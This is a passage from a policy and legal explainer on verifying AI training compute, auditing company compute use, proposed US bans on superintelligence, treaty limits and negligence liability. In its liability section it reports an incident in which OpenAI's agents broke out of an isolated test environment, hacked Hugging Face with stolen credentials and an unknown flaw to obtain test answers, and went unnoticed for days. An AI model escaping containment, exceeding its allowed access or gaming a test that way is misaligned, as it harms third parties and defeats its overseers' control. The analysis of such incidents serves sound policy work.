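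*A system overview for near term low trust AI compute verification* proposes monitoring the network instead, so that neither side has to trust the other's chips. Devices would tap the traffic between the developer's servers and pass the evidence to a secure auditing environment, which would recompute parts of the work and release only the facts both sides had agreed to disclose. Both sides would have to rely on this environment, the checker for accurate reports and the developer for keeping everything else secret. Repeated recomputation and physical monitoring are supposed to protect them both.

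### Re-running parts of a training log

Training can be checked after the fact because it consists of many small steps. If a developer saves the model's parameters at intervals and records which data it used in between, someone else can start from one set of saved parameters, repeat the steps and check whether the result matches the next set. Jia and colleagues called this proof-of-learning.

In 2023, Yonadav Shavit adapted the idea to the enforcement of training rules. As Ansari describes the scheme, software on the chip regularly saves a copy of the parameters and computes a cryptographic hash, a short fingerprint that would change if anyone altered the copy. The software stores the fingerprint or sends it to a server the checker trusts. Inspectors later collect the logs from a sample of chips and check them against the developer's account of the run, which Shavit called a training transcript.

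Shavit wanted the checks to run on a neutral cluster that both sides trusted. A zero-knowledge proof, which establishes a fact without revealing the information behind it, would have protected the developer's secrets better, but it took too much computation for large models.

A successful check is good evidence that the recorded steps happened and led to the declared model. It doesn't rule out other training on chips whose logs the inspectors never received. A failed check is harder to interpret. Different kinds of chip round numbers slightly differently, and the differences accumulate, so an honest developer's log may not match the re-run exactly.

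*Optimistic Verifiable Training by Controlling Hardware Nondeterminism* (2024) describes a way to avoid the rounding problem. The method trains at a higher precision than the final result requires, rounds after intermediate calculations, and shares the rounding decisions with the checker. It produced exact matches across three types of Nvidia chip, but only for models with 23 million and 117 million parameters. Llama 3.1 405B is about 3,500 times the size of the larger one. In April 2026, Ansari still found no proven scheme that could check a frontier run at a reasonable cost.

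### How many records to check

Nobody would re-run an entire frontier training run just to check it, so inspectors would have to take a sample. If a share f of the records is false and they check n records at random, the chance of finding at least one false record is

P = 1 − (1 − f)^n

If a fraction f of the records are false and inspectors check n of them at random, the chance that they miss every false one is (1 − f)^n. If 1 percent are false and they check 300, that chance is 0.99^300, or about 5 percent, so they have about a 95 percent chance of finding at least one.

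| Share of records that are false | 30 checked | 300 checked | 3,000 checked |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 96% | Over 99.9% | Over 99.9% |
| 1% | 26% | 95% | Over 99.9% |
| 0.1% | 3% | 26% | 95% |

The total number of records hardly affects how many need checking once the total is much larger than the sample. If a log has 10,000 equal segments, checking 300 of them would require repeating 3 percent of the training. For Llama 3.1 405B, that would take about 925,000 chip-hours, or 39 days on a neutral cluster of a thousand H100s.

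The result holds only if the developer commits to the log before the inspectors choose their sample and cannot predict the choice. The check must also detect every false record the inspectors pick. If it detects only half of them, the effective f falls from 1 percent to 0.5 percent, and 300 checks have only a 78 percent chance of finding a false record.

True records also have to pass. If rounding or a hardware fault makes 1 percent of true records fail, then by the same arithmetic an honest developer will face at least one false alarm in 95 percent of audits. Inspectors would have to measure the usual failure rate beforehand and treat a single mismatch as a reason to ask questions.

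Records also differ in how much compute they cover. Suppose one false record in a log of 10,000 covers a tenth of all the compute. If every record is equally likely to be chosen, a sample of 300 will include it 3 percent of the time. If the inspectors choose records in proportion to their compute, 30 draws will find it 96 percent of the time. For a compute limit, it is therefore better to calculate the sample size from the share of compute covered by false records than from the share of records that are false.

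Most importantly, the log has to be complete, because inspectors cannot find an unrecorded run in it, however many entries they sample. They therefore have to know how many chips the developer has and account for every chip's hours, including idle time. This is the same chip accounting used to search for undeclared training.

If the log is complete, large lies are easy to find. Suppose a developer uses 2 × 10^26 FLOP for training but declares only 9 × 10^25, just under the American threshold, by labelling the rest as other work. It has mislabelled 55 percent of the compute, and ten draws in proportion to compute would almost certainly include some of it. A developer only slightly over the limit would be much harder to catch, but it would have gained less. Finding one false record wouldn't prove that the total was over the limit, although a law could make a knowingly false record a breach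 in itself.

### Auditing a company's whole compute

*Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation* (Dean and Larsen, November 17, 2026) proposes applying sampling to everything an AI company does with its chips. The aim is to slow AI development by reducing the share of compute that goes into making models more capable. In one example, that share falls from 66 percent to 20 percent, while 51 percent goes to serving customers.

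The company would first log every piece of work, with its chip-hours, chip type, time and user. For research, it would also record the code and data. It would then convert different chips to a common unit, estimate how much compute sat idle, and use AI and human reviewers to separate capabilities work from everything else. Next it would publish the totals, perhaps every two weeks, with an estimated error rate and any discrepancies an outside auditor couldn't resolve. Finally, the auditor would verify the disclosure.

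The published report would also describe perhaps 30 projects that the company had classified as non-capabilities work, chosen at random and weighted by compute. If a tenth of the compute in that category belonged to capabilities research, the sample would include at least one such project about 96 percent of the time. But a reader would still have to recognize it from the description, and Dean and Larsen admit that the boundary is hard to define. They count any work that improves capabilities as capabilities research, even if it also improves safety. A company under pressure to lower its capabilities share could classify many borderline projects in its own favor without lying outright.

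Dean and Larsen don't think the basic version could withstand that pressure. They claim that stronger auditing could limit the error to about 6 percent, even if companies had good reason to cheat. This is an argument about a proposed system. A trial in which testers planted false entries would be better evidence.

A 6 percent error would be far too large for enforcing a ban on individual runs, though it might be tolerable in a scheme meant to move compute from one broad use to another. If the error is a share of the company's total compute, a company with a million H100s could use 60,000 of them for something other than what it reported. At 40 percent utilisation, those chips could complete a run of 10^26 FLOP in about seven weeks. An authority enforcing a limit on single runs would therefore need to audit the largest jobs individually.

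AI Frontiers' *An International AI Slowdown Is Ready Whenever Politicians Are* roughly suggests that inspectors begin with the jobs that use the most compute and check whether they are for capabilities research. This is a sensible way to use a small number of inspectors, but it requires a complete list of jobs.

Dean and Larsen also want false reports to be punishable. They would first put the disclosures in the frameworks that SB 53 requires companies to publish, then move them into financial disclosures or a regulation with stronger penalties. They expect chief executives and boards would then check the figures more carefully themselves to avoid signing something false. That seems plausible, and it would cost the state very little.

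### Secrecy, privacy and the difference a border makes

Nearly all of these checks require a developer to reveal something it would rather keep secret. A training log can contain the code, the data and many intermediate versions of a valuable model, and each copy an inspector holds adds to the risk of theft. Neutral clusters and pre-agreed disclosures reduce the danger, but Ansari argues that perfect privacy and perfect verification are incompatible.

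Audits can also expose customers' secrets. Dean and Larsen would let auditors see transcripts of what models were asked to do, except where the company had agreed not to retain the customer's data. That exception protects the customer, but it leaves the auditor with a count of chip-hours and much less evidence of how they were used.

The burden on employees could be heavier. Scher's list includes monitoring software on researchers' work devices, and secure offices where they can't bring their own phones. He warns that governments could misuse these powers for political repression or to suppress legitimate research. Whistleblower channels carry much less of this risk, which is another reason to set them up first.

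Within its own borders, a state can compel cooperation by demanding records, obtaining search warrants and punishing companies that refuse to answer. Ansari thinks that cloud records, customer identity checks and workload classification are enough to support reporting and licensing duties like those in the EU's AI Act. These methods are already available or nearly so. They are much less useful when the chips are in another country, or when a company owns its chips and has no cloud provider to report on it.

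Under a treaty, the government that controls the territory may itself be running the secret project. Other members could put little trust in its assurances, and a foreign inspector couldn't ask the local police to force open a door. Members would want evidence that didn't depend on that government's honesty, such as on-chip counts and re-run training logs. Ansari's central finding is that the methods a treaty would need most are generally the least mature, with physical inspection the main exception. He also worries that chip manufacturing may spread to more countries before the other methods are ready, which would make it harder to require new features in every chip. So he advises governments to pay for the research now and not to pass laws that assume it has succeeded.

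States may also refuse methods that work. Some proposals would let an outside authority disable a chip if its owner broke the rules. Most countries import their advanced chips, and few would want a foreign government, probably the American one, to be able to turn off their data centres. Requiring several governments to agree before a chip is disabled might make this more acceptable, but nobody has worked out a detailed arrangement. Koopmanschap and Barten leave such objections out of their analysis, but concede that these objections may stop verification before the technical limits do.

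Mistakes are also harder to resolve between states. A domestic company that a regulator accuses because of a faulty sensor can go to court. *There is no need for mutually trusted chips* warns that an international agreement would quickly collapse if inspectors treated every technical fault as a deliberate violation. But if a cheating state could blame every anomaly on a fault, it would have less to fear from inspection. The article recommends testing the system in advance to learn what causes false alarms, and agreeing on a series of increasingly intrusive investigations that ends in a finding of either error or malice.

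## Banning training above a limit

A ban on large training runs would avoid the arguments over safety plans that can arise under California's and the EU's rules. Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar proposed the Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act in the US Congress on September 23, 2026. Their bill would temporarily stop the development of models above a compute threshold and permanently ban models with certain abilities. Perrigo (2026) reported in *The Growing Push to Ban Superintelligent AI* that a UK bill also sought to ban superintelligence.

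### The pause and the permanent ban

*Sanders superintelligence ban would pause AI and jail violators* (Stan, 2026) reports that the proposed pause would begin immediately and cover systems trained with 10^25 or more operations. The pause would end once a new Department of Artificial Intelligence was fully staffed and had set clear rules. After that, any company that built or sold such systems would need a charter from the department. Companies would also have to submit plans before developing a model and get final approval before releasing it to the public, according to Roll Call's *AI ‘superintelligence’ ban proposed by Casar, Sanders* (2026).

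The bill would require a provider that reaches 10^25 FLOP to stop. The EU uses the same threshold, but it requires the provider to notify the Commission and lets it continue working.

The government alone would determine when the pause ended, and a developer could do nothing to shorten it, however safe its model was. A president who wanted a long pause could leave posts in the department empty, and one who disliked the law could appoint people to write lenient rules quickly.

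The scope of the permanent ban is less clear, and its sponsors, Sanders and Casar, changed the definition of superintelligence within three weeks. Their summary from early September, *The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act*, defined it as a system that could "match or exceed" human cognitive performance across a broad range of domains or tasks, or could easily be modified to do so. Their September 23 press release, reprinted in Orlando Advocate's *Sanders, Casar Introduce Legislation to Create New Federal Agency*, instead describes an AI that exceeds human performance across most domains. A model that only matched human performance would meet only the first definition. Both versions also cover any system capable of disempowering humanity, including by overthrowing the US government.

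The bill also forbids systems well short of superintelligence. In an article for Reason, a libertarian magazine, Del Schlangen quotes the bill's definition of a "superintelligence precursor characteristic" as anything that "could lead to" superintelligence. The bill lists six such traits and bars anyone from developing, possessing, funding or deploying a system that displays any of them. The first is the capacity to "automate or greatly accelerate" AI research and development. Others include the capacity to hack into computers, help design nuclear, chemical or biological weapons, deceive humans, and modify the system's own functions.

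The maximum penalty for individuals is 20 years in prison. Tom's Guide's *A new bill could ban powerful AI in the US* reports that it would apply to certain company decision-makers, and to individuals outside companies, who recklessly violate the law. American criminal law usually defines recklessness as consciously disregarding a substantial and unjustifiable risk, so a prosecutor wouldn't have to show that an executive meant to break the law or was certain of breaking it.

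Companies would face what the sponsors call the "corporate death penalty", which MeriTalk's *Sen. Sanders Introduces Bill to Ban Superintelligent AI* describes as a legal action that forces a company to dissolve, cancels its charter and permanently ends its business. The state could also seize intellectual property and assets connected with a violation. The department would not need a conviction to order a company to disconnect a dangerous system from the internet, modify it or disable it.

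None of this is law. The two versions of the bill, S. 5493 in the Senate and H.R. 10538 in the House, are in committee, according to Landes's *Congresswoman Calls for AI Superintelligence Ban*. Democrats won both chambers in November, but bills lapse when a Congress ends, so the sponsors will have to reintroduce it in January 2027. They would then need President Trump's signature or a two-thirds vote in each house to override his veto. In September he told the United Nations, "We will only encourage superintelligence," as Common Dreams' *Sanders, Casar Unveil Bill to Ban AI Superintelligence* reports.

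Casar has since suggested starting with a "skinny bill" against recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems design better AI systems. He thinks some Republicans might support it. When an interviewer asked how such a ban would work, he pointed to the larger bill. But Schlangen notes that the larger bill uses the term "recursive self-improvement" only once and never defines it.

### What a prosecutor would have to prove

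A prosecutor wouldn't need a victim under any of these rules. The table sets out what he would need instead.

| | Pause | Ban on precursor traits | Ban on superintelligence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Act | Developing the system during the pause | Developing, possessing, funding or deploying it | Developing, deploying, acquiring or distributing it |
| Feature of the system | Training compute of at least 10^25 FLOP | At least one trait that could lead to superintelligence | Outperforms people in most domains, or could destroy or disempower humanity |
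| Recklessness | Ignoring a known risk of reaching the limit | Ignoring a known risk that the system has the trait | Ignoring a known risk that the system is superintelligent |
| Main evidence | Chip records, training logs, budgets | Capability tests and experts | Capability tests, experts and forecasts |

A prosecution under the pause would depend on the compute count. If the prosecutor could prove the total only to within 30 percent, the margin the European Commission allows, the estimate would have to reach about 1.43 × 10^25 for the lowest possible figure to exceed the limit. Any lower estimate would leave room for reasonable doubt. Few defendants would benefit from this margin, because a company trying to compete with today's leading models would probably exceed the limit many times over.

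Recklessness would also be easy to show. Companies budget for large runs months ahead, so staff will have recorded how much compute a run needs and a senior employee will have approved it. A developer that hid the run would be harder to catch, but it would have little defense once investigators had the records.

The sponsors also want to penalise attempts to get around the pause. A company that rented the chips and started a run planned for 5 × 10^25 FLOP might be guilty of an attempt before the run reached 10^25. Convicting someone of an attempt usually requires proof of intent, which a signed training plan could provide.

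The prosecutor would have a far harder case under the permanent ban. To show that a model outperforms people in most domains, he would first need a list of domains. If the list has 100 entries, the model might beat the average adult in 80 of them and the best specialists in 20, so it would count as superintelligent only when compared with the average adult. Someone would also have to decide whether repairing a boiler counts as a cognitive task, and whether writing a passable legal brief in ten seconds beats writing an excellent one in a week.

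The other half of the definition is no easier to prove. Nobody can safely let a model try to overthrow the federal government to see whether it could. A prosecutor would have to build the case from smaller demonstrations, such as successful cyberattacks, persuasive messages and long plans carried out in simulation. The defense could call experts to say that these skills don't amount to an ability to disempower anyone, and the jury would have to decide which side's forecast to believe.

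Recklessness might then be the easiest part of the case to prove. If the bill had been law in August, a prosecutor could have used OpenAI's announcement that it couldn't rule out Critical cyber capabilities in Astra as evidence that any executive who let the work continue knew of the risk. The prosecutor would still have had to prove that the model had the forbidden trait.

If the sponsors are right about what a superintelligence could do, a trial after somebody has built one may also come too late to matter. In practice, prevention would depend on the pause and the precursor traits, and the permanent ban's role would be to define their purpose.

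### International proposals

Proposals for international agreements set limits ranging from 10^24 to 10^27 FLOP. Aaron Scher and colleagues' 2025 draft treaty sets the limit at 10^24, with a lower limit of 10^23 for further training of an existing model. Without the lower limit, a country could keep improving a large model it already had. Training between 10^22 and 10^24 FLOP would be legal but monitored.

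Anthony Aguirre, a physicist who co-founded the Future of Life Institute, proposed a much higher training cap of 10^27 FLOP in *Keep the Future Human* (2025). He also proposed limiting the speed at which any system could run to 10^20 FLOP/s, about the peak speed of 100,000 H100 chips. If only training were capped, a company could run a permitted model on any number of chips, and the model could then work faster, or on more tasks at once, than people could supervise.

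In their 2025 book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares suggest, as a first step, that nobody should be allowed to own more than eight of the most advanced chips of 2024 without international monitoring.

| Proposal | Strict limit | Below or beside that limit |
|---|---|---|
| Scher and colleagues | 10^24 FLOP, or 10^23 for further training | Monitoring from 10^22 FLOP; registration of clusters above the power of 16 H100s |
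| Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act | 10^25 FLOP during the pause | Ban on precursor traits; charters after the pause |
| Aguirre | 10^27 FLOP for training, 10^20 FLOP/s for running a system | Compute accounting and licences that depend on risk |
| Yudkowsky and Soares | No single figure for a run | Monitoring above eight advanced chips |

Training times help explain the low hardware limits. At 40 percent utilisation, 16 H100s perform about 6.3 × 10^15 operations a second and would need five years to reach Scher and colleagues' strict limit of 10^24 FLOP. An owner who stayed below the registration line would therefore have trouble breaking the ban alone, but could reach 10^22 FLOP, where monitoring of training begins, in about 18 days.

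Llama 3.1 405B would be illegal to train under the draft treaty or during the American pause, but it used only about 4% of the compute Aguirre's limit allows. GPT-3, which used roughly 3 × 10^23 FLOP, would be legal under all of these limits. Scher and colleagues' limit would therefore cut the compute allowed for a new model to somewhere between what GPT-3 and Llama 3.1 405B used, while Aguirre's allowed more than the largest models of its day had used.

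A low limit leaves a larger safety margin as algorithms improve, but it is harder to enforce, and governments are less likely to accept it if it bans training their companies already do. A high limit restricts current developers little, though it may still allow dangerous training. Sanders and Casar chose a limit near the bottom of the range for a country that already has many larger models, which is partly why their bill has provoked such strong reactions.

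### Testing before release

Senator Josh Hawley, a Republican, proposed a milder approach a year earlier in the Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act, S. 2938. It would cover systems trained with more than 10^26 operations. The Department of Energy would have 90 days to set up a testing program. Developers would have to take part and provide whatever the program requested, including details of a model's training and design. According to Congress.wiki, nobody could deploy an advanced system without meeting those duties, and violations would carry a penalty of at least $1 million a day.

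The fine is a minimum, so a company that refused to comply for a month would owe at least $30 million, whereas California's SB 53 allows at most $1 million per violation. Congress Docket describes a program of standardised and classified tests, with testers trying to break through a model's safeguards as a skilled attacker would. The department would send each developer a formal report on the risks it found, develop ways to contain dangerous systems, and propose options for permanent oversight. According to BillTrack50, the program would end after seven years unless Congress renewed it.

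This bill would be easy to enforce, because a missing document or a refusal to submit a model is simple to prove. But it requires developers to take part in the tests without setting a score that a model has to reach, so a developer could cooperate fully, receive an alarming report and release the model anyway. The bill also doesn't stop anyone from training a model. A true licence lets the authority refuse permission, as the charters and approvals in the Sanders and Casar bill would.

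Hawley's bill has moved no further than theirs. Legisletter's *S. 2938* lists the bill's last action as referral to the Senate commerce committee on September 29, 2025. But a conservative senator's support suggests that mandatory federal testing could attract votes that a ban can't.

### Models that may already be illegal

Schlangen mainly objects that the Sanders and Casar bill would outlaw models people already use, relying largely on the sponsors' own words. They say in their press release that today's models can break through restrictions to hack into computers and "can automate research to build smarter AI". The bill lists both abilities as forbidden. Schlangen also cites an estimate by the evaluator METR that Anthropic's models were recently improving on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as in an earlier period, mostly because AI was helping with the research. He says people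 can argue over whether a doubling "greatly" accelerates research, but that "automate" raises no such question of degree.

A defense lawyer would respond that a model that writes code and runs experiments while people choose the questions hasn't automated the whole process of AI research and development, which is the capacity the trait describes. A press release also doesn't prove what any particular model can do. But a single trait is enough for a violation, and the capacity to deceive humans is much harder to dispute, because almost any capable chatbot can write a convincing lie on request. A prosecutor would also be interested in Anthropic's own warning about Mythos 5 without its safeguards.

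The word "possess" is also a problem because companies have published the parameters of many models, and people keep copies on their own computers. If one of those models displays a listed trait, a student who downloaded it could be in possession of an illegal system. The requirement to prove recklessness might protect him, since he probably never thought about the risk, but a researcher who studied deception in the same model would have a weaker defense.

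The sponsors might reply that they intend to stop some current work. Casar said the bill would "immediately halt other dangerous AI capabilities", and named AI's capacity to develop new AI in place of humans. The new department would supervise the removal of such abilities, so a company might be able to fix a model and keep it. Casar also told reporters that the bill wouldn't pause all AI systems. That is true of the compute limit, which doesn't apply to smaller models, but it is much less clear for the list of traits.

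### Vague terms and free speech

A criminal law that covers nearly everything leaves prosecutors to decide whom to charge, which the constitutional rule against vague laws is partly meant to prevent. In *Johnson v. United States* (2015), the Supreme Court struck down a clause that lengthened prison sentences for people with earlier convictions for crimes posing a "serious potential risk" of injury. The clause was too vague because judges had to imagine the ordinary case of a crime, such as burglary, and guess how dangerous it was. The court saw no general problem with asking a jury whether someone's actual conduct had created a substantial risk.

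By that standard, much of the bill could survive. A jury deciding whether a particular model helped a tester design a biological weapon would be judging a real system and real results. The catch-all phrase "could lead to" looks weaker, because a jury would have to predict what the model might one day become, which resembles the guesswork the court rejected. The list of six traits narrows the phrase but gives no scale for measuring "deceive" or "greatly accelerate".

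Defenders of the bill could point out that it requires recklessness. The Supreme Court has said that a required mental state can reduce a law's vagueness, since someone who knew of the danger can't easily claim to be surprised by the law. The department could also write tests that turned the traits into scores. In *Touby v. United States* (1991), the Court let the Attorney General temporarily ban new drugs, even though people could then go to prison for making them. Congress might similarly let an expert body keep a list of forbidden test results. But those rules would come only after the department existed, and the traits would be illegal as soon as the bill took effect unless Congress delayed that part.

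The pause doesn't have this problem because its limit is an exact figure, like the one California's judges upheld for drivers. If a court struck down the list of traits, it could leave the 10^25 limit in force.

A developer might also argue that the First Amendment protects training as expression, because engineers express ideas in code and choose what a model learns. American courts have accepted that computer code can be speech. But in *Universal City Studios v. Corley* (2001), a federal appeals court upheld an order against publishing a program that unlocked encrypted DVDs, reasoning that the order targeted what the program did.

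Courts usually judge such restrictions by a test from *United States v. O'Brien* (1968), a case about a man who burned his draft card. The government must have an important interest unrelated to suppressing a message, and it must restrict expression no more than that interest requires. A compute limit fits the first requirement well, because it depends on the amount of computation and not on the model's output. The second requirement would be a closer question, because a developer could argue that the state might test and contain large models without stopping their development. The government would then have to explain why that wasn't enough.

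The ban on systems that can deceive humans is more vulnerable to a free-speech challenge, because whether a statement deceives depends on its content. A court might still accept the ban because it targets an ability rather than an opinion. No appellate court appears to have decided whether training a model is protected speech, so both sides would argue from cases about quite different technology.

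### Losing research, or losing it to other countries

ITIF, a technology policy think tank in Washington, opposed the bill as soon as the sponsors announced it. ITIF (2026) called a ban on advances in AI "a profound mistake" because more capable systems could speed up medical and scientific research, raise productivity and lower costs for families.

Casar also talks about medical breakthroughs, some of which need much less compute than the limit allows. ESM3, a large protein model that EvolutionaryScale released in 2024, took about 10^24 FLOP to train, a tenth of the threshold. A specialised laboratory could continue such work throughout the pause. But ITIF's point was about more capable systems, and many of the leading general models are well over the limit. If their successors would have helped researchers find a treatment two years sooner, the pause would delay that treatment by two years,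 though nobody can say in advance how likely that is.

The charters would allow some of this harmless research after the pause, since a company could then propose a large model and defend it. The amount would depend on how long the department took to open and how often it rejected proposals. A ban blocks far less harmless research when companies have a working way to get approval.

Other critics accept the danger but doubt that one country should stop alone. Casar told reporters that people in the technology industry, among others, had objected to a mandatory pause in the United States without an international agreement. If Chinese developers kept training, companies not subject to American law might build the same models a little later. American engineers and investors might follow the work abroad.

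The bill tries to deal with this by directing the government to seek agreements that ban superintelligence everywhere, and to use export controls in the meantime. Export controls give the United States some leverage, because a developer that moved abroad would still need thousands of advanced chips, most of which depend on American companies. They would work much better against such a developer than against a rival state with its own chips. The president would also have to pursue the agreements in earnest, but Trump told the United Nations that he opposed any "globalist scheme to control" AI.

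The strength of this objection depends on which danger a pause is meant to reduce. If superintelligence would be disastrous whoever built it, an American pause would still stop many of the developers closest to building it and give diplomats more time. But a pause by one side could make things worse if the main fear is that a hostile government will get there first. The Alliance for Secure AI, which shares the sponsors' worries about superintelligence, praised them for taking it seriously but called for "a more measured approach". Its chief executive, Brendan Steinhauser, had earlier urged Trump and Xi Jinping to make a deal that each could verify.

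### Harm that nobody can undo

Sanders answers most of these objections by saying that Congress must act "before it is too late". He calls AI "an existential threat to humanity" and has compared the possible damage to the Chernobyl disaster or a global pandemic. Timing matters because, although a court can make a company pay for a crashed car or a stolen database, it can't restore a dead population, and nobody would be able to pay for a catastrophe on that scale.

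The sponsors support the argument with recent events, including the July break-in at the company Hugging Face by OpenAI's models. Their office says that AI companies have promised to stop if their technology outran their safeguards, but that none has taken meaningful steps to back up that promise. This was too harsh even when they wrote it, because OpenAI had paused some training in August, though on its own terms. Casar complains that no other industry works on voluntary commitments based on a company's own tolerance for risk.

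Some people inside the industry agree with him. The Los Angeles Times' *Sen. Bernie Sanders unveils bill to ban artificial superintelligence* (2026) quotes Juan Felipe Cerón Uribe, a safety researcher at OpenAI, as saying that superintelligence could go "extremely right or extremely wrong" and that "we shouldn't be playing such games." The computer scientist Geoffrey Hinton puts the chance that AI wipes out humanity at 10 to 20 percent, according to Common Dreams' *Urgent Calls to Halt AI Race Grow*. These are informed judgments, not measurements, but a legislator who thought Hinton's estimate ten times too high would still face a risk of 1 or 2 percent, far more than any government would accept from a power station.

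The sponsors must also show that the banned runs are the ones that carry the risk. Companies have trained many models above 10^25 FLOP without a catastrophe, so the danger has to come from some later model that nobody can yet identify. If any conceivable disaster justified a ban, the state could forbid almost any new technology. The sponsors therefore need evidence that models are approaching the dangerous level of ability and that developers can't control them. Their best evidence is models that break out of their test environments.

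The risk of irreversible harm is also a better argument for a pause than for a permanent ban. If researchers may know much more in five years, a government that waits can decide then whether to allow the training, but it would no longer have that choice after a fatal mistake. Waiting also does irreversible harm to patients who would have lived if a treatment had arrived sooner. But a later Congress could lift a pause or repeal a permanent ban, so even the ban is less final than the outcome it is meant to prevent.

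### The Chemical Weapons Convention as a precedent

Governments have already agreed to ban the development of something dangerous whether or not anyone uses it. The Chemical Weapons Convention, which took effect in 1997 and has 193 member states, bans developing, producing, acquiring, stockpiling, transferring and using chemical weapons. It also requires each member to make these acts crimes under its own law. In the United States, a person who knowingly develops a chemical weapon can go to prison for any number of years, even if the weapon never leaves the laboratory. The 20-year maximum in the Sanders and Casar bill isn't unusual by comparison, although the bill requires only recklessness, while the chemical weapons law requires knowledge.

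The convention also covers chemicals with legitimate uses. It can't simply ban chlorine, for example, which has killed soldiers but is also used to disinfect water. Instead, it defines a toxic chemical as a weapon unless the owner intends it for a permitted purpose, such as industry, medicine or research, and has a type and quantity that fits that purpose. For a short list of the most dangerous chemicals, including sarin, a country may hold no more than one tonne in total, and only for research, medical, pharmaceutical or protective purposes.

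That limit is the part most like a compute threshold, because an inspector can prove a breach by weighing what they find. An AI treaty could also copy the wider structure, with national criminal laws, declared sites, routine inspections and closer control as the quantity grows.

A test of purpose works poorly for AI. Someone who makes 50 tonnes of nerve agent has no believable innocent explanation, but a company that trains a model with 10^26 FLOP may honestly intend to sell a coding assistant and still produce a system that can design weapons. The sponsors most fear a model that does what its developer never intended. The developer's good intentions would not protect against that, and an inspector would learn little from them. A ban on AI therefore has to be based on compute or capability, and it will cover people whom a rule about purpose would exempt.

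Broad definitions caused trouble even in the chemical weapons law. Carol Anne Bond, a microbiologist in Pennsylvania, spread toxic chemicals on the car door, mailbox and doorknob of a woman who was pregnant by Bond's husband, and the woman suffered a minor burn on her thumb. Federal prosecutors charged Bond under the chemical weapons law, whose wording seemed to cover any toxic chemical used to hurt someone. In *Bond v. United States* (2014), the Supreme Court threw out the conviction because it didn't believe Congress had meant to treat a local assault as a chemical weapons case. Judges might similarly read "possess" and "deceive" in the AI bill more narrowly than the words allow, but a defendant could spend years in court before finding out.

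A laboratory can identify sarin from a trace in the soil. No comparable test can identify a superintelligence, and a smuggler could copy the parameters of a forbidden model onto a few disks. By the 1990s, most armies had also found chemical weapons to be of limited use, and giving them up cost the civilian economy little, whereas today's governments expect advanced AI to make their countries richer and their armies stronger.

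The record of the Chemical Weapons Convention supports arguments both for and against a ban on superintelligence. In July 2023, its inspectors confirmed that members had destroyed all their declared stockpiles, more than 70,000 tonnes in total. But investigators concluded that Syria's air force had dropped sarin and chlorine on its own people after the country joined in 2013. The treaty survived these atrocities, and most members kept to it. If supporters of a ban on superintelligence are right about what a single system could do, that ban may have to work without even one such failure.

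## Liability for harm that has been proved

A ban is meant to prevent the first disaster, while the liability Anthropic preferred in 2024 takes effect only after someone has suffered a loss.

In an ordinary negligence case, the claimant has to prove that the defendant owed them a duty of care and breached it, that the breach caused a loss, and that the law compensates losses of that kind. An attack by OpenAI's models in July 2026 shows how these requirements apply to AI.

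### The Hugging Face attack

OpenAI was testing how well two models, one of them unreleased, could hack in an environment that it had meant to cut off from the internet. AI agents running on the models broke out and attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. Xinhua's *California sues OpenAI over alleged cybersecurity failures* (2026) reports that about 700 agents carried out the attack over roughly two and a half days. The agents got into the company's servers with stolen credentials and a previously unknown flaw, according to Associated Press' *California Sues OpenAI, Seeking Court-Ordered Changes After the Hugging Face Hack* (2026).

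Hugging Face concluded that the agents had been trying to get the answers to a cybersecurity test. The agents accessed five customer datasets, but the company found no effect on its customers' other data, models or applications. OpenAI says it didn't realise it had lost control of the agents until Hugging Face told it about the attack days later.

### Duty and breach

If Hugging Face sued OpenAI for negligence, a duty of care would probably be the easiest element to establish. People who create a risk generally owe reasonable care to those they might foreseeably hurt, and OpenAI controlled the models, the test and the environment.

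A developer's duty is less certain when a customer misuses its model. British Columbia has sued OpenAI over a mass school shooting, alleging that the company failed to report the shooter's violent activity on ChatGPT, according to AFP's *California sues OpenAI over Hugging Face hack, says it endangered the public* (2026). A Californian claimant in a similar case could cite *Tarasoff v. Regents of the University of California*, in which the state's supreme court held in 1976 that a therapist may have to protect someone a patient threatens to kill. OpenAI could answer that a therapist knows the patient, while it has a vast number of users and no professional relationship with them.

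The duty may also cover only some losses. In 2019, in the *Southern California Gas Leak Cases*, the same court ruled that local businesses could not recover income lost when a huge gas leak drove residents away, because the businesses had suffered no personal injury or property damage. If an AI agent shut down a payment network, thousands of shops might lose a day's sales and likewise have no claim.

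To prove breach, the claimant must show that a reasonable developer would have done something differently. American judges often use a formula that Judge Learned Hand set out in 1947 in *United States v. Carroll Towing*. A defendant is careless if it leaves out a precaution for which

B < P × L

B is the cost of the precaution, P the probability of the accident it would prevent, and L the loss. If better isolation costs $10 million and eliminates a 1-in-1,000 chance of a $50 billion disaster, the isolation is worth $50 million, and a developer that omits it is negligent.

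Nobody has a good estimate of the probability of harm from a model unlike any earlier one, so claimants have a better chance if they look for ordinary lapses. The California Attorney General's Office alleges in its *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* that OpenAI ignored or missed signs in the preceding weeks that its agents had escaped. A judge can assess that kind of failure without a theory of AI risk. Proving that OpenAI was careless to train the model at all would be far harder, because the court would have to weigh the danger against all the model's possible benefits.

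### Causation and damage

Hugging Face would also find causation easy to prove, since OpenAI acknowledges that its models carried out the attack. Causation is much harder to prove when a person commits a crime with a model's help, because the victim has to show that the crime probably wouldn't have succeeded without the model. The criminal might have managed with a search engine or a competitor's product.

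Suppose an attacker would succeed with probability r₀ without the model and r₁ with it, and would have tried either way. Given that the attack succeeded, the probability that the model made the difference is

(r₁ − r₀) / r₁

The probability that a model caused a successful attack exceeds one half only if the model more than doubled the attacker's chances of success. A federal appeals court applied the same arithmetic in 1995, after the Supreme Court sent *Daubert v. Merrell Dow* back to it. The court required families who blamed a morning-sickness drug for birth defects to show that the drug had more than doubled the risk. A model that raised an attacker's chances from 10 to 15 percent would account for a third of the successful attacks, but no victim could prove that it had probably caused theirs.

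A developer can also argue that the criminal's decision breaks the chain of responsibility. This argument is weak if the crime was foreseeable, and AI companies have made such crimes foreseeable by publishing long warnings about how people might misuse their models.

Hugging Face could try to recover the cost of investigating the attack and repairing its systems. But a claimant normally can't recover damages just for having been in danger. If the agents had spent two days trying to break into a hospital's network and failed, the hospital could claim little beyond the cost of checking its computers.

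### Liability without fault

Strict liability removes the need to prove carelessness, but the claimant still has to prove causation and damage. It therefore doesn't help someone who can't trace a loss to a particular model.

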